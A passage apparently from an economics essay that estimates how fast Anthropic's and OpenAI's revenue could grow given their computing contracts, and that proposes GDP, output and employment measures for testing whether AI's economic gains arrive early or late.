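Nobody knows which row of the table is closest. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue grew by about 47 per cent in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would reach $10 trillion in about three years. But Anthropic's growth has slowed, and OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November.

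Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing contracts suggest revenue far below $10 trillion. Anthropic has committed about $900 billion to long-term purchases and leases, roughly half of it due by the end of 2030, and OpenAI has committed around $750 billion by the end of the decade. The commitments due by then total nearly $300 billion a year. Anthropic currently spends about 56 cents on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the contracts would support average combined revenue of about half a trillion dollars a year. Revenue could be much higher if the companies sign more contracts or learn to earn more from each computer, but reaching $10 trillion would still take far more computing than they have ordered.

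### Readings that would separate the two views

World growth will become more informative if AI revenue passes about $2 trillion a year. If revenue tripled in a year to reach that level, the increase would be $1.3 trillion, enough to raise world growth from 3 to about 4 per cent if it were all new output. On the same assumption, tripling to $5 trillion would add nearly three percentage points. If growth then stayed near 3 per cent, that would mean AI was mostly taking over work without adding to output, as people who expect late gains predict. Growth of 5 or 6 per cent would support Christiano's view.

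That comparison would have to exclude data centre construction and chip manufacturing. It should also cover several years, because people who lose their jobs may take time to find new ones, and their output would be missing in the meantime.

Revenue may never get that high, because AI could stop improving, competition could drive prices down, or strong complementarity could shrink AI's share of spending. Statisticians would need to track both the amount of work AI does and its revenue to tell these cases apart.

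Counts of finished products could show earlier than GDP whether the economic value of automation arrives late. For example, law firms that hand most of their document work to AI might close more cases or employ fewer people. If they employed fewer, employment records could show whether the departing staff had moved into work that still needed people. Steady growth in output from those jobs would be evidence against late gains, even if the firms buying AI produced no more themselves.
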